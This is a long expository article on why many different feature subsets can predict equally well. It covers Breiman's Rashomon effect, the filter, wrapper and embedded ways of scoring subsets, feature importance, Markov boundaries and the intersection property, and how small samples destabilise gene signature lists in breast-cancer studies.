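# Different feature subsets that predict equally well, and what this means for reading feature importance

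## Feature subsets, their quality and the scores used to rank features

In statistics and machine learning, feature selection means choosing which of the available measurements a predictive model may use. Dropping measurements can make a model faster to run, easier to understand and sometimes more accurate. Many researchers also hope to learn from the selection which measurements matter, but this is difficult because there are often several quite different selections that work almost equally well for the same prediction task.

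In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) considers the search for the best linear regression that uses five of a dataset's 30 variables. There are 142,506 ways to pick the five. The usual practice is to keep the equation with the lowest residual sum of squares (RSS), which adds up the squared gaps between predicted and observed values. But Breiman observed that, in general, many other equations have an RSS within 1% of the lowest. His three example equations use variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27; 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22; and 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears twice, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other. Someone who saw only one of these equations would get a list of important variables that the other two contradict, and their fits are too similar to justify preferring one.

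### Subsets, quality and tolerance

A feature is an input variable that a model may use for prediction, and the target (T) is the variable it predicts. The analyst picks a feature subset of size k from the n available features, and the model may use only those k. Breiman's example has n = 30 and k = 5. If the subset can be any size, 30 features form just over a billion non-empty subsets.

A selection method chooses among feature subsets by maximising a number called the subset quality, Q. Bach (2023), in *Finding Optimal Diverse Feature Sets with Alternative Feature Selection*, writes it as Q(s, X, y), where s is a list of n zeros and ones that marks the selected features, X is the table of feature values and y holds the observed target values. In the regression example, Q could be the RSS with its sign reversed.

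A subset S is near-optimal when Q(S) ≥ Q(best) − ε, where Q(best) is the highest achievable quality and ε is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. Breiman uses a relative tolerance and accepts an RSS of up to 1.01 times the minimum. The loss in explained variance that this allows depends on the data. If the best equation accounts for 90% of the variance of the target, the worst equation allowed accounts for 89.9%, but if the best accounts for only 20%, the worst allowed accounts for 19.2%. "Near-optimal" therefore means little unless an author states both the quality measure and the tolerance.

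Analysts fit a model on training data and measure its error on test data that they kept out of the fitting. A model can fit chance patterns in its training data, so its test error is a better guide than its training error to how it will do on new cases.

Breiman named no dataset for his three equations, so they are more an illustration than evidence. In the same paper, however, he trained random forests on the records of 155 hepatitis patients, using 19 features to predict whether each patient survived. (A decision tree sends each case through a series of splits on feature values until it reaches a prediction, and a random forest takes a vote among many such trees.) The forest's test error was 12.3% with all 19 features, 14.3% with either feature 12 or feature 17 alone, and no better than that with both together. If 12.3% counts as the best achievable error, then {12} and {17} are near-optimal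 subsets at a tolerance of two percentage points, though not at one, and they have no features in common. In a dataset of this size, two points amount to about three patients.

### Three ways to score a subset

Researchers classify selection methods by how they compute Q. A filter computes Q from the data without training a predictive model. The simplest filters score each feature separately, for example by its correlation or mutual information with the target, where mutual information also detects non-linear dependence. Q is then the sum of the selected features' scores. This takes almost no time to compute, but it misses features that help predict the target only in combination.

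*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives an example of two features that are useful only together. The data lie in four clumps at the corners of a square, and a point belongs to class 1 when exactly one of its two coordinates is high. Neither coordinate alone carries any information about the class, so a filter that scores features one at a time would discard both, yet together they separate the classes cleanly. Some filters also measure dependence among features. mRMR, for instance, subtracts the average dependence among the selected features from their average dependence with the target. But it still measures dependence only between pairs of variables, so it would not score these two coordinates as useful either.

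A wrapper trains a model on each candidate subset and uses the model's measured accuracy as Q. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, treat the learning algorithm as a black box that takes in features and returns an accuracy estimate, while a search procedure selects the next subset to try. Each candidate requires a round of training, so trying every subset is impractical for most problems. A common shortcut, forward selection, starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that improves accuracy most. It can fail on the four clumps because neither coordinate improves accuracy at the first step.

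Embedded methods select features during training. A decision tree uses one feature at each split and may never use some features. Some linear models penalize the size of their coefficients, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. The selection criterion is therefore part of the training algorithm and differs between algorithms.

The categories overlap slightly. One of the methods in Bach's experiments trains a decision tree on all features, measures how much each contributed to the splits, and uses those numbers as filter scores.

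### When the measures disagree

Because the measures differ, a subset can be near-optimal by one and poor by another. In the hepatitis data, features 12 and 17 tie when the model is a random forest, and {17} is within two percentage points of the best. When Breiman switched to logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, feature 12 alone gave an error of 15.7% and feature 17 alone gave 19.3%, barely better than the 20.6% from predicting survival for every patient. The 3.6-point gap between the two features corresponds to about six patients, so its exact size is uncertain.

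Kohavi and John define an optimal feature subset relative to a learning algorithm. They illustrate this with a constructed example that has no sampling noise. Three yes-or-no features have eight equally likely combinations, and the target is true when X3 is true or when X1 and X2 are both true. A decision tree with all three features can predict the target perfectly. If the learner can only use conjunctions, rules of the form "this feature and that feature", its best rule is X3 alone, which is right in seven of the eight cases, or 87.5%. The rule "X1 and X3" is right in only five. The subset {X3} is therefore optimal for the conjunction learner but 12.5 percentage points short of the best for the tree, although all three features help determine the target. Kohavi and John add that an optimal subset need not be unique, since either of two perfectly correlated features can replace the other.

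Filters can go wrong more drastically. Kohavi and John discuss an older filter, FOCUS, that looks for the smallest subset of features that determines the target for every case in the training data. If patient records include a social security number, that number alone meets this criterion, because no two patients share one. The filter can therefore select a subset that is useless for predicting the target in new patients.

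These cases are small, and two of them were constructed as illustrations. In Bach's experiments on 30 datasets with two-class targets, Q correlated only weakly to moderately with a decision tree's accuracy on test data. The subsets picked by Bach's wrapper led to a mean accuracy of 0.53, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.47 for a filter that used mutual information. A claim that two subsets are "equally good" is therefore clear only if it specifies which Q was used.

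### Subsets are not models

Breiman called the multiplicity of good models the Rashomon Effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four people give very different accounts of one incident. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) uses Rashomon sets, named after this effect, to study a feature's importance across a whole class of models. A Rashomon set contains all models of a given class whose loss (their error by some stated measure) is within a tolerance of the best model's. It is easy to confuse with a collection of near-optimal subsets, which contains only lists of features rather than fitted models with every coefficient or split filled in.

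Many different models can use the same feature subset and predict about equally well. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three features, each time from different random starting weights. He found 32 distinct solutions with the same feature subset and about equal test error, but each gave a different picture of the data.

Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023), in *Performance is not enough*, built a cleaner demonstration, the Rashomon Quartet. They generated 1,000 observations from the equation y = sin((3x1 + x2)/5) plus noise. A third feature, x3, does not appear in the equation, but all three features correlate with one another at 0.9. They trained a linear model, a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network on all three features. On test data, each model accounts for 72.9% of the variance of the target. The tree uses only x1. In the linear model, the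 coefficient of x1 is more than three times that of x2, and the coefficient of x3 is small and negative. The forest uses all three features, with x1 about twice as strong as either of the others. The network gives x1 and x2 equal weight, and its response to x3 changes direction. Biecek and colleagues tuned random seeds and settings until the scores matched, so the Quartet shows that models can perform equally well while using features differently, but not how often this happens.

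The tree also shows that a model need not use every feature in the subset it receives. Suppose the class of models is fixed, Q is the accuracy of the best model that a subset permits, and the same tolerance defines both the near-optimal subsets and the Rashomon set. Then every near-optimal subset permits at least one model in the Rashomon set, and the features that any model in the Rashomon set uses form a near-optimal subset. Neither statement holds if Q is a filter score.

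Adding a useless feature to a near-optimal subset leaves the subset near-optimal, because the best model need not use that feature. Membership in a near-optimal subset is therefore weak evidence that a feature is useful. A Rashomon set also does not automatically provide the alternative subsets. Bach points out that research on Rashomon sets mostly measures how much each feature's importance varies across models, and does not search for whole subsets that differ from one another by a required amount.

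### Three questions about an importance score

An importance score is a number expressing how much a feature matters. Permutation importance is the rise in a fixed model's error after shuffling one feature's values among the cases. Drop-and-retrain importance is the rise in error after removing the feature and training a new model. The two can disagree sharply when features contain overlapping information about the target.

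Breiman admitted that importance had puzzled him for years, and wrote that it "does not yet have a satisfactory theoretical definition". Part of the trouble is that the word can refer to what a particular model uses, what the prediction task requires, or what causes the outcome.

In the Quartet, all three questions have answers, and the answers differ. The forest uses x3, so x3 matters for that model. The task does not require x3, since the tree reaches the same accuracy without it and x3 adds nothing once x1 and x2 are known. Nor does x3 have a causal effect on y, because changing x3 by hand in the simulation would leave y unchanged. The pattern for x2 is nearly the reverse. The tree ignores x2, but x2 is part of the equation that produces y. Whether the task requires x2 depends on the tolerance, because x1 is a close but imperfect substitute for it.

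The first question is about one trained model, and anyone who has the model can investigate it. The second is about every model that someone could have trained for the task. Answering it requires a search over subsets or a theory of when one subset can replace another (the theory of Markov boundaries, which are minimal subsets that make all other features uninformative about the target).

The statistician Bradley Efron and Breiman disagreed on the third question in the discussion of Breiman's paper. Efron objected that most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causal factors. Breiman replied that the more accurately a model predicts, the more we can trust the variables it identifies as important. He is right that accuracy matters, since a model that hardly beats guessing "everyone survives" is no basis for conclusions about causes. But his reply doesn't help us choose among models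 that predict equally well, which is the situation he had described. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared the ten best models on each of 81 datasets and reports a feature that ranked first in one model and eleventh of 20 in another with almost the same accuracy. At most one of those rankings can match the process that generated the data.

In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Judea Pearl (2020) recalled first reading Breiman's paper as an attempt to separate models that describe data from models of how the data come about, although it did not explicitly use the word "cause". Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, also separates the two kinds of model, and recommends that researchers who want to find causes use causal inference methods that do not depend on any single predictive model.

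## How dependence among features makes subsets interchangeable

Whether a prediction task requires a feature depends on what information the other features provide about the target. In the Rashomon Quartet, x3 correlates with the target but adds no information about it once x1 and x2 are known. This is an example of conditional independence. A target T is conditionally independent of A given B, written T ⊥ A | B, when every value of T has the same probability given A and B as given B alone. A and B can be single features or sets of features. Even when this holds, A may be a good predictor of T by itself.

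Conditional independence is a property of the true probabilities, which an analyst would know only with unlimited data. Small samples produce more ties in predictive performance between subsets, for other reasons.

### Markov boundaries

A set of features is a Markov blanket of T if, once the set is known, the other features add no information about T. The set of all features is trivially a blanket, and adding features to a blanket gives another blanket. A Markov boundary is a blanket that would stop being one if any feature were removed. Every task has at least one, because you can start with all the features and remove them one at a time until removing any other would lose information about T.

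Under two conditions, the Markov boundary is also the goal of feature selection. Strobl and Visweswaran (2015) proved in *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* that, under these conditions, a set of features is a Markov boundary exactly when it predicts optimally and none of its proper subsets does. The first condition is that the learning algorithm can approximate any conditional distribution. The second is that the performance measure reaches its maximum only when the model gets the whole distribution of T right. Squared error doesn't meet the second condition, because the best prediction under squared error is the average of T. If a feature V affects how widely T scatters around its average but not the average itself, V belongs to the boundary, yet a regression judged by squared error predicts equally well without it.

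The boundary describes the prediction task. A particular trained model may ignore a feature in the boundary or rely on one outside it.

### When there is only one boundary

Many tasks have a single Markov boundary. The usual guarantee is the intersection property, which holds if, for all sets of features A, B and C,

T ⊥ A | B ∪ C and T ⊥ B | A ∪ C together imply T ⊥ A ∪ B | C.

Suppose an analyst already has C. By this rule, if neither A nor B would add anything once the analyst also has the other, then A and B together add nothing to C.

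Strobl and Visweswaran credit Judea Pearl with the theorem that there is only one boundary when the intersection property holds. Suppose that M1 and M2 are two different boundaries. Let C be the features they share, A the features only in M1 and B the features only in M2. Since M1 is a blanket, B is uninformative given A and C. Since M2 is a blanket, A is uninformative given B and C. By the intersection property, A and B together are then uninformative given C. All remaining features are uninformative given A, B and C, so C is a blanket by itself. But since M1 and M2 differ, at least one of them has features beyond C that it could lose and still be a blanket, which contradicts the assumption that it is a boundary.

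An exact copy of a feature violates the intersection property. Let X be a useful predictor of the target T, and let X′ be its copy. Neither adds information about T once the other is known. The intersection property would then imply that neither predicts T, which is false. So {X} and {X′} are both Markov boundaries. If a task has a single Markov boundary of ten features and someone adds one copy of each, the task then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 boundaries.

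*On the Intersection and Composition Properties of Conditional Independence* (Boege, 2025) surveys the conditions under which the intersection property holds. The simplest is a strictly positive probability density, which means that every combination of values can occur. A feature X and its copy X′ violate this condition because they never take different values. But the property can hold without positivity. For continuous densities, *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014) gives a necessary and sufficient condition, which concerns whether the region of possible values is connected. Strobl and Visweswaran describe such a region as one that can be connected by lines parallel to the axes.

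### What two interchangeable features must share

Two features can be exactly interchangeable without being copies. Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, constructed a network of three genes, A, B and C, and a disease variable T that has two Markov boundaries, {A, C} and {B, C}. Neither A nor B determines the other, yet each conveys the same information about T, and the tie remains with unlimited data. (In this network A is a cause of T and B is not, so the tie in prediction does not extend to causes.)

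As a simpler example, let A and B be whole numbers from 0 to 99, random except that they are always both even or both odd, and let T depend only on whether A is even. A and B are far from being copies, since knowing A leaves 50 possible values for B and their correlation is about 0.0003. But each shows whether A is even, so either one gives all the information about T that the other could.

Boege describes a general test for discrete features, based on work by the information theorists Gács and Körner. An analyst lists the values of A in one column and the values of B in another, then draws a line between any two values that can occur together. If the lines join all the values into one network, A and B cannot be exactly interchangeable unless both are useless for predicting T. If the values fall into separate pieces, the analyst can tell from either feature alone which piece a case belongs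 to. When the two features are interchangeable, all their information about T lies in which piece the case belongs to. In the example there are two pieces, the even numbers and the odd numbers.

Two informative yes-or-no features can each make the other redundant for prediction only if they are always equal or always opposite. Features with more values can do this even when neither determines the other.

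Exact ties also break easily. If an even A occurs with an odd B in one case in a million, a line joins the two pieces and {A} becomes the only Markov boundary, even though B still predicts T almost perfectly.

### Strongly and weakly relevant features

An older classification comes from *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994). A feature is strongly relevant if it is informative about T given all the other features. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but is informative given some smaller set of the others, possibly the empty set. It is irrelevant if it is uninformative given every set of the others.

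One example has five yes-or-no features. X4 is the negation of X2, X5 is the negation of X3, and the eight possible combinations are equally likely. The target T is X1 xor X2, which is true when exactly one of X1 and X2 is true. X1 is strongly relevant, X2 and X4 are weakly relevant, and X3 and X5 are irrelevant. An analyst who kept only the strongly relevant features would keep only X1, which by itself predicts T no better than a coin flip.

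John and colleagues recognised that the analyst needs one of X2 and X4. But the term "weakly relevant" covers both features like these, which carry information the model needs, and features like x3 in the Quartet, which are superfluous. The classification is least helpful when every useful feature has a copy, because no feature is then strongly relevant, and an analyst who keeps only strongly relevant features would discard all the useful ones.

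They thought exact negations were unlikely in practice but pointed out that ordinary data coding has the same effect. An analyst often codes a colour with four possible values as four indicator columns, with a 1 in the column for the colour that applies and a 0 in the others. Any three columns determine the fourth, so none of the four is strongly relevant, however well colour predicts the target.

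A classification based on Markov boundaries avoids the problem. An informative feature is indispensable if it belongs to every boundary, replaceable if it belongs to some but not all, and redundant if it belongs to none. In the xor example, X1 is indispensable and X2 and X4 are replaceable. In the Quartet, x1 and x2 are indispensable and x3 is redundant. The classes allow no tolerance, so x2 is indispensable even though the decision tree does not use it and reaches the same test accuracy as the other models.

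Indispensable features turn out to be the strongly relevant ones under a new name. Wang and Wang (2017), in *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects*, give a short proof:

1. Suppose X is not strongly relevant. Then all the other features together make X uninformative, so they form a blanket. Deleting features from this blanket until no more can go leaves a boundary, and X is not in it.
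2. Suppose some boundary M lacks X. Adding every feature except X to M gives another blanket, so X is uninformative given all the other features, and X is not strongly relevant.

A task therefore has a single Markov boundary exactly when its strongly relevant features form a Markov blanket by themselves. So the older classification works well only when there is one boundary.

### Smallest sets and minimal sets

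The proof depends on what "minimal" means. A Markov boundary is minimal in that removing any feature from it loses information about the target, but it can still contain more features than another boundary. The result fails under definitions that count only the smallest sets.

Suppose the available features are A and B, two independent coin flips that both affect T, and X, which encodes the pair as a value from 0 to 3. {X} is a boundary, and so is {A, B}, because neither A nor B can replace the other. No feature is strongly relevant, since A and B determine X and X determines both of them. By the definition of a boundary used here, all three are replaceable. If only the smallest sets count, {X} is the only solution. X then looks indispensable and A and B look redundant, even though A and B together can predict T as well as X can.

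Markov boundaries can differ much more in size when features sum to a constant, as the shares of different microbes in a gut sample do. *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* (Bhaduri, Ma and Janson, 2025) gives a simplified example in which the probability of colorectal cancer depends only on the share of one microbe, X1. Because the shares add up to 1, the other p − 1 shares determine X1. So {X1} and {X2, …, Xp} are both Markov boundaries, with no feature in common. The other shares determine each share in the same way, so no feature is strongly relevant, and any test for strong relevance is powerless.

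A common remedy is to drop one column, but Bhaduri and colleagues show that the result depends on which one. Tests on the remaining columns correctly single out X1 if the analyst drops any other share, but if the analyst drops X1, all the others appear to matter. Bhaduri and colleagues would choose {X1} because a biologist would find one responsible microbe far more plausible than all the others acting together. That is a sensible argument about what causes the disease, but an ideal predictor would do equally well with {X1} or with all the other shares.

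### Same accuracy, same predictions or same information

Two feature subsets can be equivalent in three senses. For a given learning algorithm and loss, they are performance-equivalent if the best model the algorithm could learn from each, given unlimited data, has the same expected loss. They are model-equivalent if those two models also make the same prediction in every case. They are information-equivalent if, once either subset is known, the other adds no information about the target T. This last definition doesn't depend on an algorithm or a loss.

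Any two Markov boundaries of a task are information-equivalent, because once the features in either one are known, the remaining features add no information about the target. Any subset that is information-equivalent to a boundary is a Markov blanket, though it may contain features that could be removed without losing information about the target.

Performance equivalence is a much weaker condition. Let T = X + Y, where X and Y are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction of T from either feature alone is the value of that feature, which accounts for half the variance of T, so {X} and {Y} are performance-equivalent under squared error. But the two sets of predictions are uncorrelated, and each feature is the part of T that the other misses, so the only Markov boundary of T is {X, Y}.

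Neither subset in that example is close to the best achievable accuracy, but the same thing can happen among near-optimal subsets. Let T = W + X + Y, again with independent features, where W has variance 98 and X and Y each have variance 1. Then {W, X} and {W, Y} each explain 99% of the variance, and all three features together explain 100%. Both pairs are near-optimal at a tolerance of one percentage point, even though X and Y are independent.

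Two subsets can give identical predictions and still carry different information about the target. Let W, X and Y be independent coin flips, and let T be true when W is true or when exactly one of X and Y is true. X and Y each reveal nothing about T without the other, so the best model using either {W, X} or {W, Y} assigns T a probability of 1 when W is true and one half when W is false. The subsets are therefore model-equivalent, but they are not information-equivalent, because someone who has W and Y and then learns X can predict T with certainty. An analyst who compared only the two models' predictions would miss this, because the extra information improves predictions only in a model that uses all three features.

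The choice of loss can also create ties between subsets. Suppose T is true in 90% of cases with X = 1 and in 60% of cases with X = 0, and both values of X are equally common. The most accurate classifier always predicts "true" and is right 75% of the time, with or without X, so {X} is equivalent to having no features when predictions are judged by accuracy. X does improve predictions under a loss that scores probabilities, because it lowers the average uncertainty about T, measured as entropy, from 0.81 to 0.72 bits.

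Information equivalence is also limited because it concerns what an ideal learner could extract. If X follows a standard normal distribution and T = X, then {X} and {X³} are information-equivalent. But a linear regression on X explains all the variance of T, while one on X³ explains only 60%, so the two subsets are not interchangeable for someone who can only fit linear models.

### Twenty noisy measurements of one quantity

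Most ties an analyst meets are probably less exact than the tie between a feature and its copy. For example, twenty features might all measure the same hidden quantity Z with independent errors, so that X_i = Z + e_i. In this example, Z and the errors are normally distributed, with variance 1 for Z and 0.5 for each error, and the target is Z.

Every feature is equally reliable, so the best prediction from k of them depends only on their average. Averaging leaves Z unchanged but reduces the error variance to 0.5/k. Any k features therefore explain the same share of the variance of Z, 1/(1 + 0.5/k) = k/(k + 0.5).

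| Features used (k) | Variance of Z explained | Number of subsets that tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 20 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 190 |
| 5 | 90.9% | 15,504 |
| 10 | 95.2% | 184,756 |
| 20 | 97.6% | 1 |

If the analyst may use only five of the twenty features, all 15,504 possible subsets predict equally well, and four of them can be chosen so that no two share a feature. But there is only one Markov boundary, because the joint density is positive everywhere and the intersection property therefore holds. The boundary contains all twenty features because each measurement reduces the error a little further, so every feature is strongly relevant and therefore indispensable.

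The five-feature subsets predict equally well but contain different information. X1 to X5 explain 90.9% of the variance, as do X6 to X10, but all ten together explain 95.2%. Models trained on these two subsets also make different predictions, which correlate at about 0.91.

Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) show in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* that, under squared error, the lowest error achievable with a subset S exceeds the lowest achievable with the Markov boundary by the average squared difference between their best predictions. They prove that, under conditions that include a positive density, this difference is zero only for subsets that contain the whole boundary. But the theorem doesn't set a minimum for the loss from leaving features out. Here the loss is 6.7% of the variance with five features and 2.3% with ten. At a tolerance of three percentage points,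 any nine of the twenty features are enough. A task can therefore have exactly one Markov boundary and hundreds of thousands of near-optimal subsets.

### From near-copies to copies

In the same example, the exact classes change abruptly when the error variance reaches zero, even though predictive accuracy changes smoothly. With an error variance of 0.001 instead of 0.5, a single measurement explains 99.9% of the variance of Z. There is then little practical reason to collect all twenty, but each is still indispensable. With an error variance of exactly zero, each measurement is a Markov boundary by itself, and all twenty become replaceable.

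Wang and Wang prove that no score for a replaceable feature can satisfy all of the following conditions. The score must depend only on the joint distribution of the features and the target, and it must change only slightly when that distribution changes slightly. If there is a unique boundary, the score must be zero for a feature outside it and, for a feature inside it, at least as large as the information that the feature adds to the rest of the boundary. Suppose the data contain a feature and its exact copy. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the copy makes the original part of the only boundary, so the original's score must be clearly positive. Adding the noise to the original instead excludes it from the boundary, so its score must be zero. But the two distributions are almost identical, so the two scores should be close. Wang and Wang state the theorem for measures of causal strength,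 but their conditions involve only the joint distribution, so the same difficulty affects scores that describe what a prediction task requires.

Researchers disagree about how often exact ties occur in real data. In *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries*, Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013) consider tasks with several Markov boundaries to be common in practice. Strobl and Visweswaran think that most distributions satisfy the intersection property, and that small samples could explain the experimental results that suggest otherwise. Strobl and Visweswaran's view seems more plausible for separately measured quantities, because independent measurement errors make exact ties unlikely. But many datasets also contain columns computed from other columns, such as indicators, percentages or the same length in two units, and these create exact ties that more data will not remove.

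### Why correlations between pairs are a poor guide

Checking which pairs of features correlate strongly can miss substitutes entirely. Let X1 and X2 be independent coin flips, let X3 = X1 xor X2, and let T equal X3. Any two of the three features are independent, so every measure of dependence between pairs is zero, including mutual information. Yet {X3} and {X1, X2} are both Markov boundaries of T, and either can replace the other with no loss of information about T. Correlations between pairs can also be weak in the microbe example. If the p shares have the same distribution and every pair has the same correlation, that correlation is −1/(p − 1), or −0.01 with 101 microbes, although any 100 of the shares together determine the remaining one exactly.

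A strong correlation is also not enough to make two features substitutes. Any two of the twenty noisy measurements correlate at 0.67, and each still adds information to the other nineteen. In other tasks, dropping one of two features that correlate much more strongly can remove almost all of the accuracy. Suppose a dataset records people's body weight in January and February, with the same variance in both months and a correlation of 0.99, and the target is the change between the two. The two weights together give the change exactly. If an analyst drops one of them as a near-duplicate, the best linear prediction from the other explains only 0.5% of the variance in the change.

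## How limited data leave many subsets indistinguishable

In a sample of cases, two subsets can appear equally good even when one predicts better, and two subsets that really are equally good will usually get slightly different scores. More data reduces both errors, but it cannot separate subsets that predict exactly equally well.

### How precisely a test set measures accuracy

Suppose a model classifies 90% of cases correctly in the long run, and an analyst tests it on 400 cases. The standard error, the typical gap between measured and true accuracy, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. About 95% of such test sets would give an accuracy between 87% and 93%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

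If the analyst tests two such models on separate sets of 400 cases, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 2.1 percentage points. Testing both models on the same cases usually gives a smaller standard error, because the cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out.

For example, one model might get 364 of the 400 cases right and another 356, a gap of two percentage points. The first model alone might be right on 9 cases and the second alone on 1. If the models were equally accurate, each of those ten cases would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. But the same gap could come from a split of 34 cases to 26, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 37% of the time. Models trained on very different subsets often err on different cases, so they are harder to compare than models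 that share most of their features.

Failing to find a difference does not show that two subsets are equally good. If only the first subset's model is right on 34 of 400 test cases, and only the second's is right on 26, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy gap runs from about −1.8 to 5.8 percentage points. An analyst whose tolerance is one point can't tell whether the second subset is near-optimal. Even if the measured gap were zero, and exactly one model were right on only 5% of cases, it would take about 1,900 test cases to show that the models are within one point of each other.

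These calculations also treat both models as fixed. A new training sample would give a different model from the same subset, and we cannot tell from a single test set how much its performance would differ.

### Why the best of many subsets looks better than it is

Suppose an analyst tries 1,000 subsets, each of which gives a model with a true accuracy of exactly 90%, and tests each model on 400 cases. If the models' errors are independent, the highest measured accuracy will be about 94.5%. The model that achieves it is no better than the rest, and its expected accuracy on new cases is still 90%. Real models trained on overlapping subsets make many of the same errors, so the highest measured accuracy is usually inflated by less, but the inflation grows with the number of subsets tried.

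The winner's inflated score also distorts the search for alternatives. With a tolerance of two points, the analyst would accept only the subsets that scored at least 92.5%, about 50 of the 1,000, even though all 1,000 are equally good. One remedy is to choose the subsets on one set of cases and measure their accuracy on another.

An analyst who tries only a few subsets can still get a misleadingly high success rate, because the rate also depends on how the cases are divided into training and test data. *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer Capture the Same Biological Processes?* reports that researchers repeated published cancer analyses with many different divisions and found that many of the published success rates were overoptimistic, since a typical division gave a lower rate.

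### Eight lists of 70 genes

In 2002, van 't Veer and colleagues published a list of 70 genes whose activity in a breast tumour helps predict whether the cancer will spread within five years. Other groups published lists for similar purposes, but the lists had little in common. For example, one list of 456 genes and another of 231 shared only 17.

The groups had studied different patients with different equipment and statistical methods, any of which might have explained the disagreement. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, removed these differences by applying van 't Veer's method to van 't Veer's own data. The data covered 96 patients and, after filtering, 5,852 genes. The method ranks the genes by how strongly they correlate with the outcome in 77 training patients, builds a classifier from the top 70 and tests it on the other 19 patients.

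Ein-Dor and colleagues then built classifiers from the next 70 genes, the 70 after that, and so on down the ranking. Seven of these lower-ranked groups predicted as well as the top 70, though no two groups shared a gene. The lowest of the seven contained the genes ranked 701 to 770. To check that this result did not depend on the choice of training patients, they repeated the analysis with 1,000 random divisions of the 96 patients into training and test sets. In over 70% of the divisions, at least one lower-ranked group matched or outperformed the top 70 on both training and test patients.

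With only 19 test patients, similar test results are weak evidence that two groups of genes predict equally well. Each patient accounts for 5.3 percentage points of accuracy, and at an accuracy of 80% the standard error is about 9 points, so two groups that tied could easily differ by ten points in true accuracy. There were also dozens of lower-ranked groups, so the chance that at least one matched the top 70 genes by luck is much higher than the chance that any particular one did. But luck does not explain how well the lower-ranked groups predicted. When Ein-Dor and colleagues shuffled the patients' outcomes, the classifiers got about half of the 19 wrong, as guessing would. The lower-ranked genes do carry information about the outcome, although the study could not establish that any group was within a few points of the best possible accuracy.

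### Why the gene rankings fluctuate

The top 70 genes also changed depending on which patients were included. Ein-Dor and colleagues repeatedly picked 77 of the 96 patients and listed the 70 genes most correlated with the outcome. Any two groups had at least 58 patients in common, yet their lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. They also used bootstrapping, which draws patients at random and can pick the same patient more than once, to imitate independently recruited groups. The average overlap then fell to 12.2 genes. Two lists drawn at random from the 5,852 genes would share fewer than one gene on average, so the rankings contain real information, but most of a list would change if another hospital repeated the study.

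The top genes' correlations with the outcome were between 0.3 and 0.5. Ein-Dor and colleagues estimated the sampling noise by splitting the patients into separate groups, measuring how much each gene's correlation varied from group to group, and extrapolating to groups of 77. The noise was about 0.1. The standard formula for N cases, (1 − r²)/√(N − 1), also gives about 0.1 for a correlation r of 0.3 and N = 77.

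Suppose one gene has a true correlation of 0.40 with the outcome and another has 0.35. If their sampling errors are independent, the weaker gene will rank above the stronger one in about 36% of studies with 77 patients. A study would need about 2,400 patients for the gap between the two correlations to be twice its standard error. In the breast-cancer data, 1,234 genes correlated with the outcome by a test designed to keep false positives to about a tenth of the list. With so many candidates for 70 places, even a gene ranked around 1,000th had some chance of entering the top 70 in another sample.

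Ein-Dor and colleagues concluded that a gene's rank on a prognostic list does not necessarily reflect its importance in the disease. Several genes that biologists had already linked to cancer ranked far below the top 70. IL-6, which helps tumour cells survive, ranked 502nd. They recommended that researchers looking for treatment targets examine the whole list of outcome-related genes, and that short lists be used only for prediction. They also suspected that breast cancer comprises several diseases, each controlled by different genes. A controlling gene's correlation with outcome would then depend on how many patients in the sample happened to have the disease it controls.

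### How many patients a stable list needs

Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated how the expected overlap between two gene lists grows with the number of patients. They concluded that breast-cancer studies would need several thousand patients for two lists to share half their genes. The calculation assumes that each gene's measured correlation is its true value plus noise, and that the noise is independent from gene to gene.

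Jacobovic (2017) argues in *Are Thousands of Samples Really Needed to Generate Robust Gene-List* that these assumptions conflict with others researchers commonly make about gene data. For example, if the genes and the outcome jointly follow a normal distribution, the noise in different genes' correlations is generally not independent. Jacobovic also simulated data that severely violated the 2006 assumptions. The procedure for checking those assumptions did not detect the violation, and the estimated sample size was too high. This doesn't establish that the estimate for the real breast-cancer data was also too high.

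Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, used a larger dataset to partly check the 2006 prediction of 20% overlap with 500 to 800 patients. Kim pooled eight breast-cancer datasets, with 1,372 patients in total, from the same type of microarray, a chip that measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. Kim then repeatedly drew random groups of patients from the pool and listed the 100 genes most strongly associated with survival in each group. On average, two lists shared 1.3% of their genes with 100 patients per group and 16.6% with 600, which is close to the predicted 20%.

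Lists from two independent studies of 600 patients would probably overlap by less than 16.6%, because the groups behind that figure shared patients. Two random groups of 600 from a pool of 1,372 have about 262 patients in common, while two groups of 100 have about 7, so some of the increase in list overlap with group size must come from shared patients.

It took far fewer patients to get consistent predictions than consistent gene lists. Kim trained classifiers on different random groups of patients and compared their predictions for the same 100 test patients. With 100 training patients, two classifiers agreed on 83% of the test patients on average, and with 500 they agreed on 97%. (These classifiers used every gene that passed a significance test rather than the top 100, so the two results do not describe exactly the same lists.) But the classifiers were still often wrong. Their best average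 error rate was 34.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

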